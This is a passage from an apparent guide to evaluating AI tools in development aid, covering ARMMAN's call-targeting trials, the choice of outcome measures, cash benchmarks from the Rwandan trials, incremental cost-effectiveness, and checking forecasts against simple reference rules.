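Rotation was a fair comparison because it used the same number of calls, but a slightly better rule was available. In the first week, all of the model's calls went to mothers who had stopped listening, while 36 per cent of rotation's calls went to mothers who were still listening. A health worker could avoid most of those unnecessary calls by phoning only mothers who had missed the previous week's messages. The trial didn't test this rule, so it can't show how much the model's finer predictions added.

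*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial with 9,000 mothers, which compared two versions of the model with no calls but had no rotation group. The version trained to predict mothers' behaviour as accurately as possible reduced lost engagement by 10 per cent. The version trained directly on how much listening its choices would produce reduced it by 31 per cent. Prediction accuracy, a natural measure at the model level, was therefore a poor guide even to engagement.

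### What the calls did for health

By 2024 the system had served 350,000 mothers, but nobody had shown that the extra listening changed what they did. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, tested whether it did with 34,453 mothers, half of them randomly assigned to a group in which the model chose whom to call. They also ran the model on the comparison group to list the mothers it would have chosen, but nobody phoned those mothers. Interviewers then asked roughly 1,550 mothers from the two lists 23 questions about health and the programme, without knowing which group each mother belonged to.

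Dasgupta and colleagues highlight improvements on three questions:

- 28.3 per cent of the mothers who had received a call were taking iron tablets after the birth, against 23.4 per cent of the comparison mothers (p = 0.098).
- 30.6 per cent were taking calcium, against 24.4 per cent (p = 0.041).
- 83.6 per cent gave the "correct" answer about their baby's birth weight, against 76.6 per cent (p = 0.008).

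In *Making every call count*, Google told the public that the mothers were about 22 per cent more likely to take iron and 28 per cent more likely to take calcium. These are relative increases, and the absolute gains were five and six percentage points.

The evidence for the three highlighted results is weak. With 23 questions, about one should pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. A strict correction for that many tests would require a p-value of about 0.002, and none of the three results meets it. They also come from only two of the study's three cohorts, and the third showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that mothers in the third cohort already listened more and had less to gain. That may be true, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

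The comparison was also uneven because the researchers left out mothers who hadn't answered the health worker's call but couldn't leave out similar mothers from the comparison group. Mothers who answer calls may be more likely to take their tablets. An earlier survey that included everyone the model had selected found no conclusive effect.

An answer to the birth-weight question counted as correct if the baby weighed 2.5 or more, presumably in kilograms, which is the usual threshold for low birth weight. A mother who accurately reported 2.3 would apparently have been marked wrong. The score seems to measure how heavy the babies were, although the paper and Google both present it as evidence that mothers were better informed. When interviewers asked mothers whether they knew the weight, 99 per cent in both groups said yes.

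The study compared AI-chosen calls with no calls, so even if the calls helped, calls made in rotation might have helped as much. ARMMAN therefore has reasonable evidence that AI-chosen calls increase listening, weaker evidence that the AI chooses better than rotation, and only a hint that the calls change mothers' behaviour.

### What engagement can stand for

Kilkari, a similar Indian programme that had reached more than 10 million families, shows how little listening figures can reveal about a programme's effects on health. LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, randomly assigned 5,095 pregnant women to receive its weekly calls or not. On average, 65 per cent of the women assigned to the calls heard at least half the content of those they answered. Yet the calls had no detectable effect on exclusive breastfeeding, the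 main outcome. In the group assigned to the calls, use of reversible contraception was 3.7 percentage points higher, and slightly more children had their vaccinations at ten weeks.

A developer can use engagement to find out whether a product is failing and to compare two versions of it. To use engagement as a substitute for measuring health, the developer needs evidence that the product's way of raising it improves the specific health outcome for the people using the product. A correlation between listening and health isn't enough, because people who listen more may have been more careful about their health to begin with. The Playbook suggests combining several early measures into an index that predicts the long-term outcome, but someone first has to measure that outcome in enough people to check the prediction.

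### Who usually picks the measure

People tend to choose measures that fit their own work and that they have the resources to collect. The table shows common tendencies, and individual organisations may differ.

| Who chooses | Tends to favour | May overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor or developer | Users, satisfaction, best results | People who gave up, average results |
| Funder | People reached, cost per person, figures it can add up across grants | Whether those people are better off |
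| Ministry | Coverage, national targets, savings | Quality, people outside the public service |
| Clinicians | Accuracy, safety, workload | Patients' travel, fees and lost wages |
| Affected people | Money, time, respect, access to a person | Slow or invisible effects, such as bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics |

Digital Green says on its website that it has raised farmers' incomes "by up to 24%", which is a best result. Staff of the Gates Foundation and GIZ, the German development agency, co-wrote *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026), a report on five farm-advice tools. Its headline result is a net promoter score of about 60 from 800 farmers. That score is the percentage of users who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who are unenthusiastic, such as 70 per cent minus 10 per cent. It measures satisfaction,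 and a farmer can be satisfied with advice that makes no difference to the harvest.

Developers often have good reasons for choosing quick measures. For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed organisations that build or use AI tools. Better health or access to justice can take years to appear, the software changes in the meantime, and small teams can't afford long trials. Adalat AI, which works on court backlogs in India, therefore treats higher productivity as a sign of better justice. Faster courts may well be fairer, but defendants might also want to know whether judges still read the evidence, which productivity doesn't measure.

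Sometimes nobody chooses a measure of success. The digital-rights group Access Now conducted 70 interviews for *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026) and concluded that individual curiosity and need drive the use of AI in aid organisations more than strategy or measurable benefit does.

Farmers and patients seldom have much say in what counts as success. The Playbook recommends interviewing users to improve products and surveys, but its policy brief gives users no part in deciding which outcome matters most. Its listed contributors come from research institutes, funders, developers and similar bodies, and none come from a farmers' or patients' organisation.

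### When farmers wanted to sell more

Well-meaning programme staff can still choose the wrong measure of success. Farm-advice services often aim to raise yields, but IFPRI's *Selling more rather than growing more* (2026) reports that farmers valued digital advice more for helping them sell. IFPRI says this challenges common assumptions about how people use such apps.

The choice of outcome measure can reverse a judgement about which tool is better. Suppose a farmer harvests ten bags of tomatoes, sells five at $30 each and loses the rest because she can't find a buyer in time. One app helps her grow eleven bags, but she still sells five and earns $150. Another app leaves her harvest at ten bags but finds buyers for seven, so she earns $210. An evaluator who measured only yields would recommend the first app and report that the second had no effect. The FarmerChat trial in Kenya avoids this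 mistake by measuring household income as well as yields.

The PlayPump's promoters made a similar mistake. They counted pumps and people served, but the Zambian women who had to work the pumps disliked them.

### A procedure for choosing measures together

A funder or ministry can share the choice without giving up on rigour:

1. **Ask before choosing the tool.** Talk separately to groups that may want different things, such as women, tenant farmers and people without phones. Include people who have stopped using a similar service. Ask what would be better in a year's time if the project worked, and what might go wrong.
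2. **Turn the fears into limits.** If patients say they would accept a longer wait but not the loss of a nurse's visit, write that down as a condition. The ePOCT+ researchers set a limit of this kind on treatment failures, and parents could help to choose such limits. Name the person who must pause the project if it crosses one.
3. **Choose one main outcome.** State how it will be measured, when, in whom, and how large a change would justify the cost. List the harms to count and the groups whose results will appear separately.
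4. **Try out the questions.** Ask a few people to explain each survey question in their own words, as LeFevre and colleagues did before the Kilkari trial. Work through the scoring with invented answers too, which would probably have exposed the problem with ARMMAN's birth-weight question.
5. **Publish the plan before anyone sees the results.** Put it in a public registry that records the date of every change, and explain each change.
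6. **Separate the evaluator from the seller.** The evaluator should hold the data, have the right to publish any result, and receive the same payment whatever the result is.

The Kilkari trial shows why a public plan matters. LeFevre and colleagues added contraception as an outcome after first registering the trial. They disclose this and explain that, among other reasons, husbands often answer the shared phone and contraception depends on both partners. Their final paper treats exclusive breastfeeding as the main outcome and contraception as secondary, but the abstract of their earlier protocol, *Are stage-based health information messages effective and good value for money*, lists both as primary outcomes, along with early breastfeeding. The calls affected contraception but not exclusive breastfeeding, so the ranking changes how successful the programme looks. Readers can judge this only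 because the protocol is public. The AI Consult trials in Kenya have also led to a dispute over the primary outcome.

Few evaluators are completely independent. BBC Media Action designed Kilkari and had staff among the trial's authors. But university researchers took part, the funder had no role in the analysis, and the team published a disappointing main result. ARMMAN wrote the questions for its health survey and did the interviews. Its own ethics board approved the study, and Google employees were among the authors. Keeping interviewers unaware of each mother's group protects against biased questioning, but authors can still emphasise the two cohorts with better results.

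In Kenya, IFPRI (2025) describes its partnership with Digital Green as "long-standing". Some cooperation is necessary because only the developer can keep the software unchanged during a trial. A funder worried about the relationship could pay a university with no ties to either organisation to repeat the analysis from the raw data.

### Objections to sharing the choice

Critics of participation argue that it is often for show. Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, write that workshops and local data collection are not enough if outsiders still choose the model, the acceptable risk and the supplier. People who depend on an aid agency for food may also be reluctant to criticise it. Some funders have rules on local leadership, but a local director can still have to use measures written abroad. A meeting is more than a formality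 if participants can change something, such as the main outcome or the conditions for stopping, and if the agency publishes what they asked for and what it refused.

Agencies may also be tempted to have an LLM summarise people's comments, or even predict their views, instead of meeting them. In Vinck and Pham's tests, LLMs handled plainly stated needs such as hunger and shelter reasonably well, but did worse on discrimination and physical safety, where fear or stigma affects how people speak. An agency that relied on such summaries could miss the harms it most needed to know about.

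Another objection is that local measures make projects impossible to compare. If one district measures tomato sales and another measures hours of work saved, a ministry can't tell which app to buy. A small set of shared measures solves most of this problem. For farm advice, every project could report household income, serious losses after following the advice, cost per farmer, and separate results for women and the poorest users. Each district could then add two or three measures of its own. The Center for Global Development makes a related case for minimum standards that funders and governments can use when buying AI products, and for tracking the most vulnerable users.

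The list of outcomes has to stay short, because if ten unrelated outcomes are each tested at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. For the same reason, local measures should not replace the main outcome after the results arrive, however good the results on those measures look.

People within a community may also disagree about what counts as success. Suppose an app recommends a crop that raises household income by $100 a year but adds an hour of weeding a day, and women do the weeding. Husbands who control the money may call this a success while their wives do not, and average income would not show the disagreement. Evaluators should report income and hours separately for men and women, and project staff should ask the women in advance how much extra work would be too much.

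Choosing a single representative doesn't settle such disagreements. Commons Connect, an Indian tool that helps villages plan wells, ponds and dams, relies on "landscape stewards", usually young people or other local organisers who work between residents and the village council. Ganapathy, Heeks and Iazzolino (2026) argue in *Materialising Equity in Community-Centric AI Tools* that such tools become fairer only when their designers pay attention to who already holds power. A steward may know the village far better than a funder does but still come from a family that would benefit from a well in a particular place.

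Majority opinion shouldn't always decide what counts as success. Most parents might want antibiotics for a child with a cold, but clinicians have good reason to count unnecessary prescriptions as a harm. If most villagers like a new cash-payment app but widows without phones can no longer collect their money, the widows' loss should count as a harm even though they are outnumbered.

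## Comparing at equal cost, including with cash

A funder could give money directly to the people it wants to help instead of buying an AI tool or a simpler alternative. Economists call a comparison with this option a cash benchmark. Two trials in Rwanda show how to make one. Neither involved AI, but the method would work for many AI tools.

### A nutrition programme against cash

*Cash versus Kind* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2023) compared a child nutrition programme with cash in 248 Rwandan villages. USAID funded the programme, Gikuriro ("well-growing child"), and the charity Catholic Relief Services ran it. Families could attend classes on nutrition, farming and hygiene, join a savings group, and receive seeds or small livestock. In other villages, the charity GiveDirectly sent unconditional cash to families' mobile phones, along with a leaflet about child nutrition. Families qualified if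 they had a malnourished child, or if they were poor and included a child under five or a pregnant or breastfeeding woman.

The researchers randomly assigned 74 villages to Gikuriro, 74 to no programme and 100 to cash. In 34 of the cash villages, families received a large payment averaging $532. The other 66 were split equally among payments averaging $41, $84 and $117.

Researchers have to set the cash payments before they know what the programme will cost. McIntosh and Zeitlin expected Gikuriro to cost $119 per family, but it cost $142, so a single payment based on the estimate would have been too small. With the three smaller payments, they could see how results changed with the amount and work out what cash would have achieved at exactly Gikuriro's cost.

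The comparison also allowed for families who didn't take part. About 80 per cent of eligible families joined Gikuriro. Each family that stayed away saved the programme only 60 per cent of the cost of serving it, because the programme paid for its classes however many people came. The cost per eligible family was therefore about $142 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8), or $125; the exact figure was $124. The cash groups cost $54, $96, $121 and $517 per eligible family, including delivery.

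Leaving out adjustments for families' starting position, the researchers estimated:

outcome = a + bT + gK + c(cost − $124)

Here a is the outcome with no programme. T is 1 for families offered either Gikuriro or cash and 0 for the rest, and K is 1 only for families offered Gikuriro. The last term applies only to the cash groups, so b is the effect of cash costing $124, c is the effect of each extra dollar spent on cash, and g is how much better or worse Gikuriro did than cash at the same cost.

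For household consumption, b was 8 per cent, c was 5 per cent per extra $100, and g was −19 per cent. Gikuriro's own effect was therefore 8 − 19 = −11 per cent. The formula also predicts that the $517 payment would raise consumption by about 28 per cent, close to the measured 30 per cent. The formula assumes that benefits rise in a straight line with cost, but this matters little because one group cost $121. Most results held when the researchers fitted curves or left out one of the cash groups.

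The table shows each effect after about a year, compared with no programme. Figures in bold are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, before correcting for the number of outcomes.

| Outcome | Gikuriro ($124) | Cash of equal cost ($124) | Large cash payment ($517) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | −11% | +8% | **+30%** |
| Number of food groups eaten | +0.19 | +0.20 | **+0.55** |
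| Wealth, excluding land | +1% | +4% | +40% |
| Child's height for age (standard deviations) | +0.05 | −0.01 | **+0.09** |
| Child's weight for age (standard deviations) | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Child's upper-arm size (standard deviations) | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| Children with anaemia | 0 points | +2 points | −1 point |
| Women with anaemia | −2 points | 0 points | −3 points |
| Savings | **about +110%** | −7% | **+66%** |
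| Debt | +7% | **−73%** | −34% |
| Productive assets | +2% | **+30%** | **+80%** |
| Household goods | −37% | **+40%** | **+93%** |
| House value | −2% | −1% | **+20%** |
| Child deaths | −0.6 points | −0.4 points | **−0.9 points** |

At equal cost, neither Gikuriro nor cash clearly improved children's growth, diet or anaemia, and neither had a clear effect on vaccination or diarrhoea. Compared with cash, Gikuriro left each family with $19 more in savings, but also $8 more debt and $28 less consumption a month. The savings groups typically paid about 5 per cent interest a year, while loans cost from 22 to more than 60 per cent, so paying off debt was probably better than saving. Anyone who had compared Gikuriro only with no programme would have seen a large rise in savings, but not that families given cash consumed more and owed less.

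The large payment improved families' finances and diet much more, but the evidence that it helped children is weaker than it looks. None of the results for growth or deaths remains significant after correction for the number of outcomes. Two of 1,200 children died in the large-payment group, against 13 of 2,596 in the comparison group. At the comparison group's rate, about six would have died, so the result depends on a difference of about four deaths. The trial also didn't test a $517 version of the nutrition programme. A related programme in Burundi that cost about $700 per participant was effective, so the Rwandan result doesn't show that cash is better than nutrition programmes in general.

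Gikuriro also started more slowly, so families had received it for eight or nine months when the researchers measured the results, compared with about 12 months for cash. Local governments then wanted the programme in the comparison villages too, so the trial could not continue. Some of Gikuriro's benefits may have come later, although in a similar Kenyan trial most of the improvement in growth appeared within the first year.

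### Job training against cash

*Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* (McIntosh and Zeitlin, 2020) applied the same method to Huguka Dukore ("get trained and let's work"), a USAID job-readiness programme. The programme offered three ten-week courses, on work skills, starting a business and a trade such as tailoring, often followed by an apprenticeship. The trial included 1,848 poor, underemployed young people who had signed up for the training. Public lotteries gave 485 of them the training, 672 cash, 203 both and 488 neither. The cash payments were about $317, $410, $503 or $750.

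This time the programme cost $388 per participant, less than the expected $464. About one person in seven never properly started, so the cost per person offered a place was only $332. Even the smallest cash payment cost $394 to deliver. To compare the two at equal cost, the researchers had to extrapolate to 16 per cent below the lowest amount they had tested, which makes this comparison less secure than the one for Gikuriro. The adjustment made little difference because larger payments did not clearly do better than smaller ones, but payments below the tested range might have done less.

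| Outcome after 18 months | Training ($332) | Cash of equal cost ($332) | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work | +2 points | +4 points | No clear difference |
| Productive hours a week | +2.8 | **+5.1** | No clear difference |
| Monthly income | +31% | **+99%** | Cash |
| Household consumption | +5% | **+19%** | No clear difference |
| Participant's own consumption | +15% | **+61%** | Cash |
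| Happiness and life satisfaction (standard deviations) | **+0.19** | **+0.42** | Cash |
| Business knowledge (standard deviations) | **+0.65** | +0.11 | Training |

Cash also added more livestock and other productive assets, while both options raised savings by similar amounts. The percentages in both trials are approximate because the researchers measured money on a scale similar to a logarithm, which gives unreliable percentages for large changes. The 2020 paper describes the training group's rise in savings as a doubling in one passage and as 60 per cent in another.

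People who received both training and cash did no better than the separate effects would suggest, and they did worse on working hours and life satisfaction.

McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022), in *Skills and Liquidity Barriers to Youth Employment*, traced 98.6 per cent of the participants about three and a half years after the programmes began. Most effects had shrunk by about half, and at equal cost only business knowledge still clearly differed between the programmes. The study may have missed smaller differences, and Rwanda's Covid-19 lockdowns had closed many small businesses. Still, a funder with only the 18-month results would have been too confident that cash's advantage would last.

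### When cash is a fair comparison

McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022) explain in *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness* that the job programme suited a cash benchmark because it helped individuals, they kept most of the benefits, and money could plausibly achieve the same goals. FarmerChat, the farm-advice chatbot, meets these conditions fairly well. A farmer who gets good advice keeps the extra income, and might have earned as much by spending a cash grant on seed.

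Cash is a poor benchmark for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. No family can buy a flood-warning system with $124, even if its whole village would benefit. Gikuriro was partly a public good because it trained community health workers and taught hygiene across whole villages. An earlier version of the study, McIntosh and Zeitlin's *Cash versus Kind* (2021), reported better health knowledge and higher vaccination rates across the Gikuriro villages, where only 19 per cent of households had joined. But *Benchmarking a WASH and Nutrition Program to Cash in Rwanda*, a summary by IPA, the research organisation that ran the surveys, reported no gain in health knowledge among eligible families, which makes it harder to credit the classes for the village-wide improvements.

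Cash also does little where people can't buy what they need. $124 won't get a tuberculosis patient treated if no clinic within reach has the drugs. Where markets work badly, cash can push up food prices for neighbours who received none.

Some outcomes depend on people other than the person the aid is meant to help. In Bihar, giving patients more money would not have corrected providers' mistaken beliefs about oral rehydration salts. A malnourished baby can't decide how its parents spend a payment. For a tool that health workers use, giving the money to the clinic is a fairer benchmark. If an AI tool costs $7,500 a year per clinic, a trial could give some clinics the tool and others $7,500 a year to spend on staff, medicines or repairs.

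Even with an imperfect cash benchmark, a funder has to explain why its own priorities should override those of the recipients. McIntosh and Zeitlin call the effect of cash "a powerful statement of the outcomes that the beneficiaries themselves want changed". A funder can reply that a targeted programme can sometimes change one particular outcome more cheaply, as IPA (2018) suggested after the nutrition trial. A cash payment would have had to cost $694 to raise savings as much as Gikuriro did for $124. That advantage is valuable only if savings matter more than the consumption and assets that families gave up.

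For cheap AI tools, it makes more sense to compare equal total budgets than equal spending per person. If a farm-advice app costs $5 per farmer, a trial that gives other farmers $5 each will probably detect nothing. Serving 10,000 farmers costs $50,000, which would fund the large Rwandan payment for about 97 families. If that raised their consumption by 30 per cent, the app would have to raise the average farmer's consumption by only about 0.3 per cent to match the total gain. This assumes that the two groups start equally poor and that the effects last equally long. A good app could plausibly achieve this, but proving it would take a very large trial.

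AI can also help to deliver cash, as in Togo, where it helped to choose the recipients.

### Counting the full cost

These comparisons mean little if the costs are incomplete. McIntosh and Zeitlin counted everything each programme used, including management, transport, offices and a share of headquarters costs, and left out only what the research itself required. A family that took part in every Gikuriro activity received training and goods worth about $70, half of what the programme cost. Delivering cash also costs money, though proportionally less for larger transfers. GiveDirectly spent $66 to deliver $41 and $567 to deliver $532.

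Running the model can be a very small part of an AI tool's total cost. AI Consult's model cost of four cents, for example, excludes the clinic's computers and the staff who support clinicians. At the prices in the Rwandan study described earlier, answering one question from each community health worker every working day would cost under $80,000 a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of having experts check the answers.

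The invented budget below is for an AI tool that advises 200 health workers in 40 clinics over one year.

| Cost | How it arises | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | 200,000 consultations at 10 cents | $20,000 |
| Devices | 200 tablets at $240, each lasting three years | $16,000 |
| Connections | 40 clinics at $50 a month | $24,000 |
| Integration | Linking the tool to patient records and keeping the link working | $60,000 |
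| Training | 200 workers at $200, including cover for their shifts | $40,000 |
| Supervision | Five clinical supervisors at $14,000 | $70,000 |
| Correcting errors | Reviewing bad advice and calling patients back | $30,000 |
| Monitoring | Checking samples of advice and retesting after each model update | $40,000 |
| **Total** | | **$300,000** |

AI companies sometimes donate credits that pay for the use of their models. In this example, donated credits would cut the first year's bill from $300,000 to $280,000, but the clinics would have to pay the full amount once the credits ran out. If the model's price had tripled to 30 cents per consultation by then, the total would rise to $340,000. A budget should therefore show the full price from the start and list the donation separately.

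The result also depends on whose costs the evaluator counts. McIntosh and Zeitlin counted what USAID paid but not the trainees' time, and the first course alone took 50 full days. If an AI tool adds two minutes to each of 200,000 consultations a year, it uses about 6,700 hours, or the working time of almost four health workers. That time would not appear on any invoice, but patients would wait longer.

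The options' costs should also be compared at the same scale. GiveDirectly estimated what its payments would have cost in a programme the size of Gikuriro, about 56,000 families. Without that step, the cash would have looked unfairly expensive. Comparing the cost of an AI tool in a 40-clinic pilot with that of a paper chart that a ministry already prints nationwide would be similarly misleading.

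### What each extra success costs

Suppose the $300,000 AI tool prevents 60 treatment failures a year compared with usual care. A paper job aid, a printed chart that guides the health worker through each case, costs $90,000 with training and prevents 40 failures among the same patients. Compared with usual care, the AI tool costs $5,000 per failure prevented ($300,000 ÷ 60) and the job aid costs $2,250 ($90,000 ÷ 40).

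The $5,000 figure hides the choice that the funder faces, because the job aid would already prevent 40 of the 60 failures for much less money. The incremental cost-effectiveness of the AI tool is its extra cost divided by its extra benefit:

($300,000 − $90,000) ÷ (60 − 40) = $10,500 per additional failure prevented

Whether $10,500 is too much depends on what else the money could do. If extra nurses could prevent further failures at $7,000 per failure, the funder should buy the job aid and hire nurses. If other clinics have no job aid, $300,000 would provide it in about 133 clinics and prevent about as many failures, more than twice as many as the AI tool prevents in 40 clinics. But the option with the lowest cost per success isn't always the best. In the nutrition trial, the smallest cash payment gave the most benefit per dollar on four of five main outcomes, though most of the differences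 could be due to chance. It also left families far poorer than the large payment did.

The next table shows how the AI tool's incremental cost changes with its price and scale, assuming that integration and monitoring ($100,000) and the design of the job aid ($10,000) cost the same however many clinics there are. All other costs rise with the number of clinics. If the same clinics see twice as many patients, only the costs of model use and error correction double.

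| Situation | AI tool: cost and failures prevented | Job aid: cost and failures prevented | Cost per additional failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $300,000, 60 | $90,000, 40 | $10,500 |
| The model becomes free | $280,000, 60 | $90,000, 40 | $9,500 |
| The AI tool's total cost halves | $150,000, 60 | $90,000, 40 | $3,000 |
| Twice as many clinics | $500,000, 120 | $170,000, 80 | $8,250 |
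| Ten times as many clinics | $2,100,000, 600 | $810,000, 400 | $6,450 |
| Twice as many patients in the same clinics | $350,000, 120 | $90,000, 80 | $6,500 |

Cheaper models barely change the result, because most of the money goes on people and systems. Halving the total cost would make the AI tool a better buy than nurses at $7,000 per failure prevented, but the clinics would have to spend less on items such as supervision, and the tool might then prevent fewer failures. Adding clinics spreads the fixed costs, but it can't bring the cost per failure prevented below $6,000, because each extra group of 40 clinics adds $120,000 more for the AI tool than for the job aid and prevents 20 more failures.

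If the clinics already have the job aid, its $90,000 is spent and choosing the AI tool won't recover it. Preventing 60 failures instead of 40 then costs the full $300,000, or $15,000 for each additional failure prevented.

All these figures depend heavily on the difference of 20 failures, which a trial may measure poorly. If the AI tool prevents only 10 more failures than the job aid, the extra cost per failure prevented rises from $10,500 to $21,000. If it prevents 30 more, the cost falls to $7,000. A developer should report the range of plausible results as well as the best estimate. If that range includes no advantage over the job aid, the funder can't yet tell whether the extra $210,000 would prevent any additional failures.

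## Checking crisis forecasts against simple rules

Testing a forecast usually costs much less than testing a clinic tool, because an evaluator can compare two forecasters' predictions of the same flood with what the river did. An evaluator can also apply a simple rule to the floods of the past ten years without randomising anyone. A funder therefore has little reason to accept a claim about an AI forecast that comes without a comparison. An accurate forecast can still be useless if warnings don't reach people or people can't act on them, but checking accuracy first is cheaper.

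The check has four steps:

1. Fix the date of each forecast, and use only the data that existed then. A developer who tests a model on records that officials corrected months later is giving it information that no forecaster had.
2. Pick a simple reference forecast before seeing any results.
3. Score the model and the reference on the same events, which the developers must not have used to build or adjust the model. Forecasts published before the events happen are the safest test.
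4. Report rare onsets separately. An onset is a crisis that begins where there was none.

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) judges a major American weather model only by output that forecasters could have used at the time. According to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the NHC publishes a forecast three hours after the weather observations on which it is based, but the model needs about four hours to process the same observations. The NHC therefore evaluates the model's previous run, adjusted to the storm's current position.

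The right reference depends on what the model predicts.

| Forecast | Simple reference |
|---|---|
| Deaths in a conflict next month | The latest monthly figure, or zero |
| People needing food aid next year | This year's figure |
| Rainfall three weeks from now | The average for that time of year |
| A flood tomorrow | A warning whenever a gauge upstream passes a fixed height |
| Flu cases this week | The latest official figures, projected forward |

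Onsets need their own line in the results because a no-change rule can score very well while missing all of them. Suppose 10 of 100 districts had fighting last year. This year, fighting ends in one of them and breaks out in two that were peaceful. A rule that predicts no change is correct for 97 districts but misses both outbreaks. A model makes the same predictions, except that it also flags five peaceful districts, one of them correctly. It is correct for only 94 districts, but it gives early warning of one outbreak. Whether that warning is worth four false alarms depends on what people would do with it.

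### The skill score

A skill score measures how far a model reduces error relative to the reference:

skill score = 1 − (model's error ÷ reference's error)

Suppose a model's estimates of the number of people needing food aid are wrong by 30,000 on average, and repeating last year's figure is wrong by 40,000. The model's skill score is 1 − 30,000 ÷ 40,000 = 0.25, meaning its average error is a quarter smaller. A score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no better than repeating last year's figure, and a negative score means worse.

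The NHC uses the same formula, expressed as a percentage. Its reference for a hurricane's path is CLIPER5, a statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but no information about the state of the atmosphere. In 2025 the centre's Atlantic forecasts for 48 hours ahead had 72 per cent less error than CLIPER5. The reference also helps to show whether low errors come from good forecasting or from storms that were easy to predict. CLIPER5's own short-range errors that year were up to 8 per cent below their five-year average, so the storms were probably a little easier than usual to predict at those ranges.

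### Net benefit

A skill score doesn't show whether a forecast is good enough to act on. Suppose 1,000 villages lie along several rivers and 100 of them flood in a season. Moving people, animals and grain out of a village costs $2,000 and prevents $10,000 of losses if the flood comes. Acting is worthwhile when the risk of a flood is above a threshold, p, of 20 per cent, because 20 per cent of $10,000 is $2,000.

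A true alarm saves $8,000 after the cost of acting, and a false alarm wastes $2,000. One false alarm therefore cancels a quarter of the gain from one true alarm, which is what p ÷ (1 − p) gives when p is 0.2. Net benefit puts the two kinds of alarm on one scale:

net benefit = true alarms ÷ villages − (false alarms ÷ villages) × p ÷ (1 − p)

For an AI model with 80 true alarms and 70 false ones, this is 0.08 − 0.07 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The table compares the model with a rule that warns villages when a river gauge passes a fixed height, with warning everyone, and with warning nobody.

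| Method | True alarms | False alarms | Missed floods | Net benefit | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 80 | 70 | 20 | 0.0625 | $500,000 |
| Gauge rule | 75 | 125 | 25 | 0.044 | $350,000 |
| Warn everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 | −0.125 | −$1,000,000 |
| Warn nobody | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | $0 |

The model is the best of the four, but the gauge rule provides most of the same value. The model saves $150,000 more per season than the gauge rule, so it is worth buying only if its extra running costs are less than that.

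Simply counting mistakes would have been misleading here, because it treats a missed flood and a false alarm as equally bad, and in these villages a missed flood costs four times as much. The gauge rule makes 150 wrong calls (125 false alarms and 25 missed floods), while never warning anyone would make 100. By that count the gauge rule has a skill score of −0.5, although it saves $350,000.

The ranking also changes with the cost of acting. If families only had to carry their grain upstairs, at a cost of $200 per village, p would be 2 per cent. Warning everyone would then save $800,000, slightly more than the model's $770,000. If acting cost $5,000, p would be 50 per cent, the model would save $50,000 and the gauge rule would lose $250,000. These figures assume that the alarms stay the same whatever acting costs. A model that gives a probability for each village could do better, because more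 villages could be warned when acting is cheap and fewer when it is expensive. A funder should therefore ask for the probabilities as well as the alarms.

The people who bear the consequences should help choose p. An aid agency may see an unnecessary evacuation as a small expense, but a farmer who leaves her animals behind may disagree.

One season is also weak evidence because villages on the same river tend to flood together, so the 100 flooded villages might represent only three or four separate floods. The model's lead of five true alarms could easily come from a single river. Evaluators should test over several seasons and count floods as well as villages.

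### Aftershocks and a single neuron

In August 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues published a neural network that predicted where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. The headline in Nature's news pages was that AI "nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks". The network used 12 measures of how the earthquake had changed stress in the ground to estimate whether each small area would have an aftershock. It had six layers of 50 artificial neurons each, with 13,451 adjustable numbers, or parameters.

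The network had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the traditional measure of stress. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen place that had an aftershock than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The gap looked like a large advance for deep learning.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced the network with logistic regression, a standard statistical method equivalent to one artificial neuron. Using one measure of stress and two parameters, the regression also reached an AUC of 0.85. Several of DeVries's co-authors had found in 2017 that such measures did about this well, so they already had a stronger baseline than the one that made the network look impressive.

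Mignan and Broccardo then dropped stress, which scientists have to calculate from uncertain assumptions, and used two things that are easier to measure: r, the distance in metres from the part of the fault that broke, and d, how far the fault slipped on average, also in metres. Their formula was:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d))

This regression predicts that aftershocks are more likely close to the fault and after a bigger slip. For a slip of one metre, a place 10 kilometres away scores 0.71 and a place 100 kilometres away scores 0.19. The regression had an AUC of 0.86.

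All these models were also less useful than their AUC scores suggested. Only 5.4 per cent of the places that the network or the regression scored above 0.5 had an aftershock, so treating each such score as a warning would have produced about 18 false alarms for every correct one.

### Flu searches and old official figures

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Its appeal was speed, since official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically arrived two weeks late. In early 2013, Nature reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*).

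A comparison with a simple reference is more revealing than the size of that error, which attracted most of the attention. The reference projected the CDC's delayed figures forward and adjusted for the time of year. The table covers August 2011 to September 2013 and gives error in percentage points of all doctor visits.

| Method | Average error | Skill score against late CDC figures |
|---|---|---|
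| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 | −0.56 |
| Late CDC figures | 0.311 | 0 |
| Both combined | 0.232 | 0.25 |

Google's estimates were therefore worse than figures the government already published for free. Adding them to the CDC data still removed a quarter of the error. A funder should ask for this third row whenever a new source of data competes with an old one, because the best choice may be to use both.

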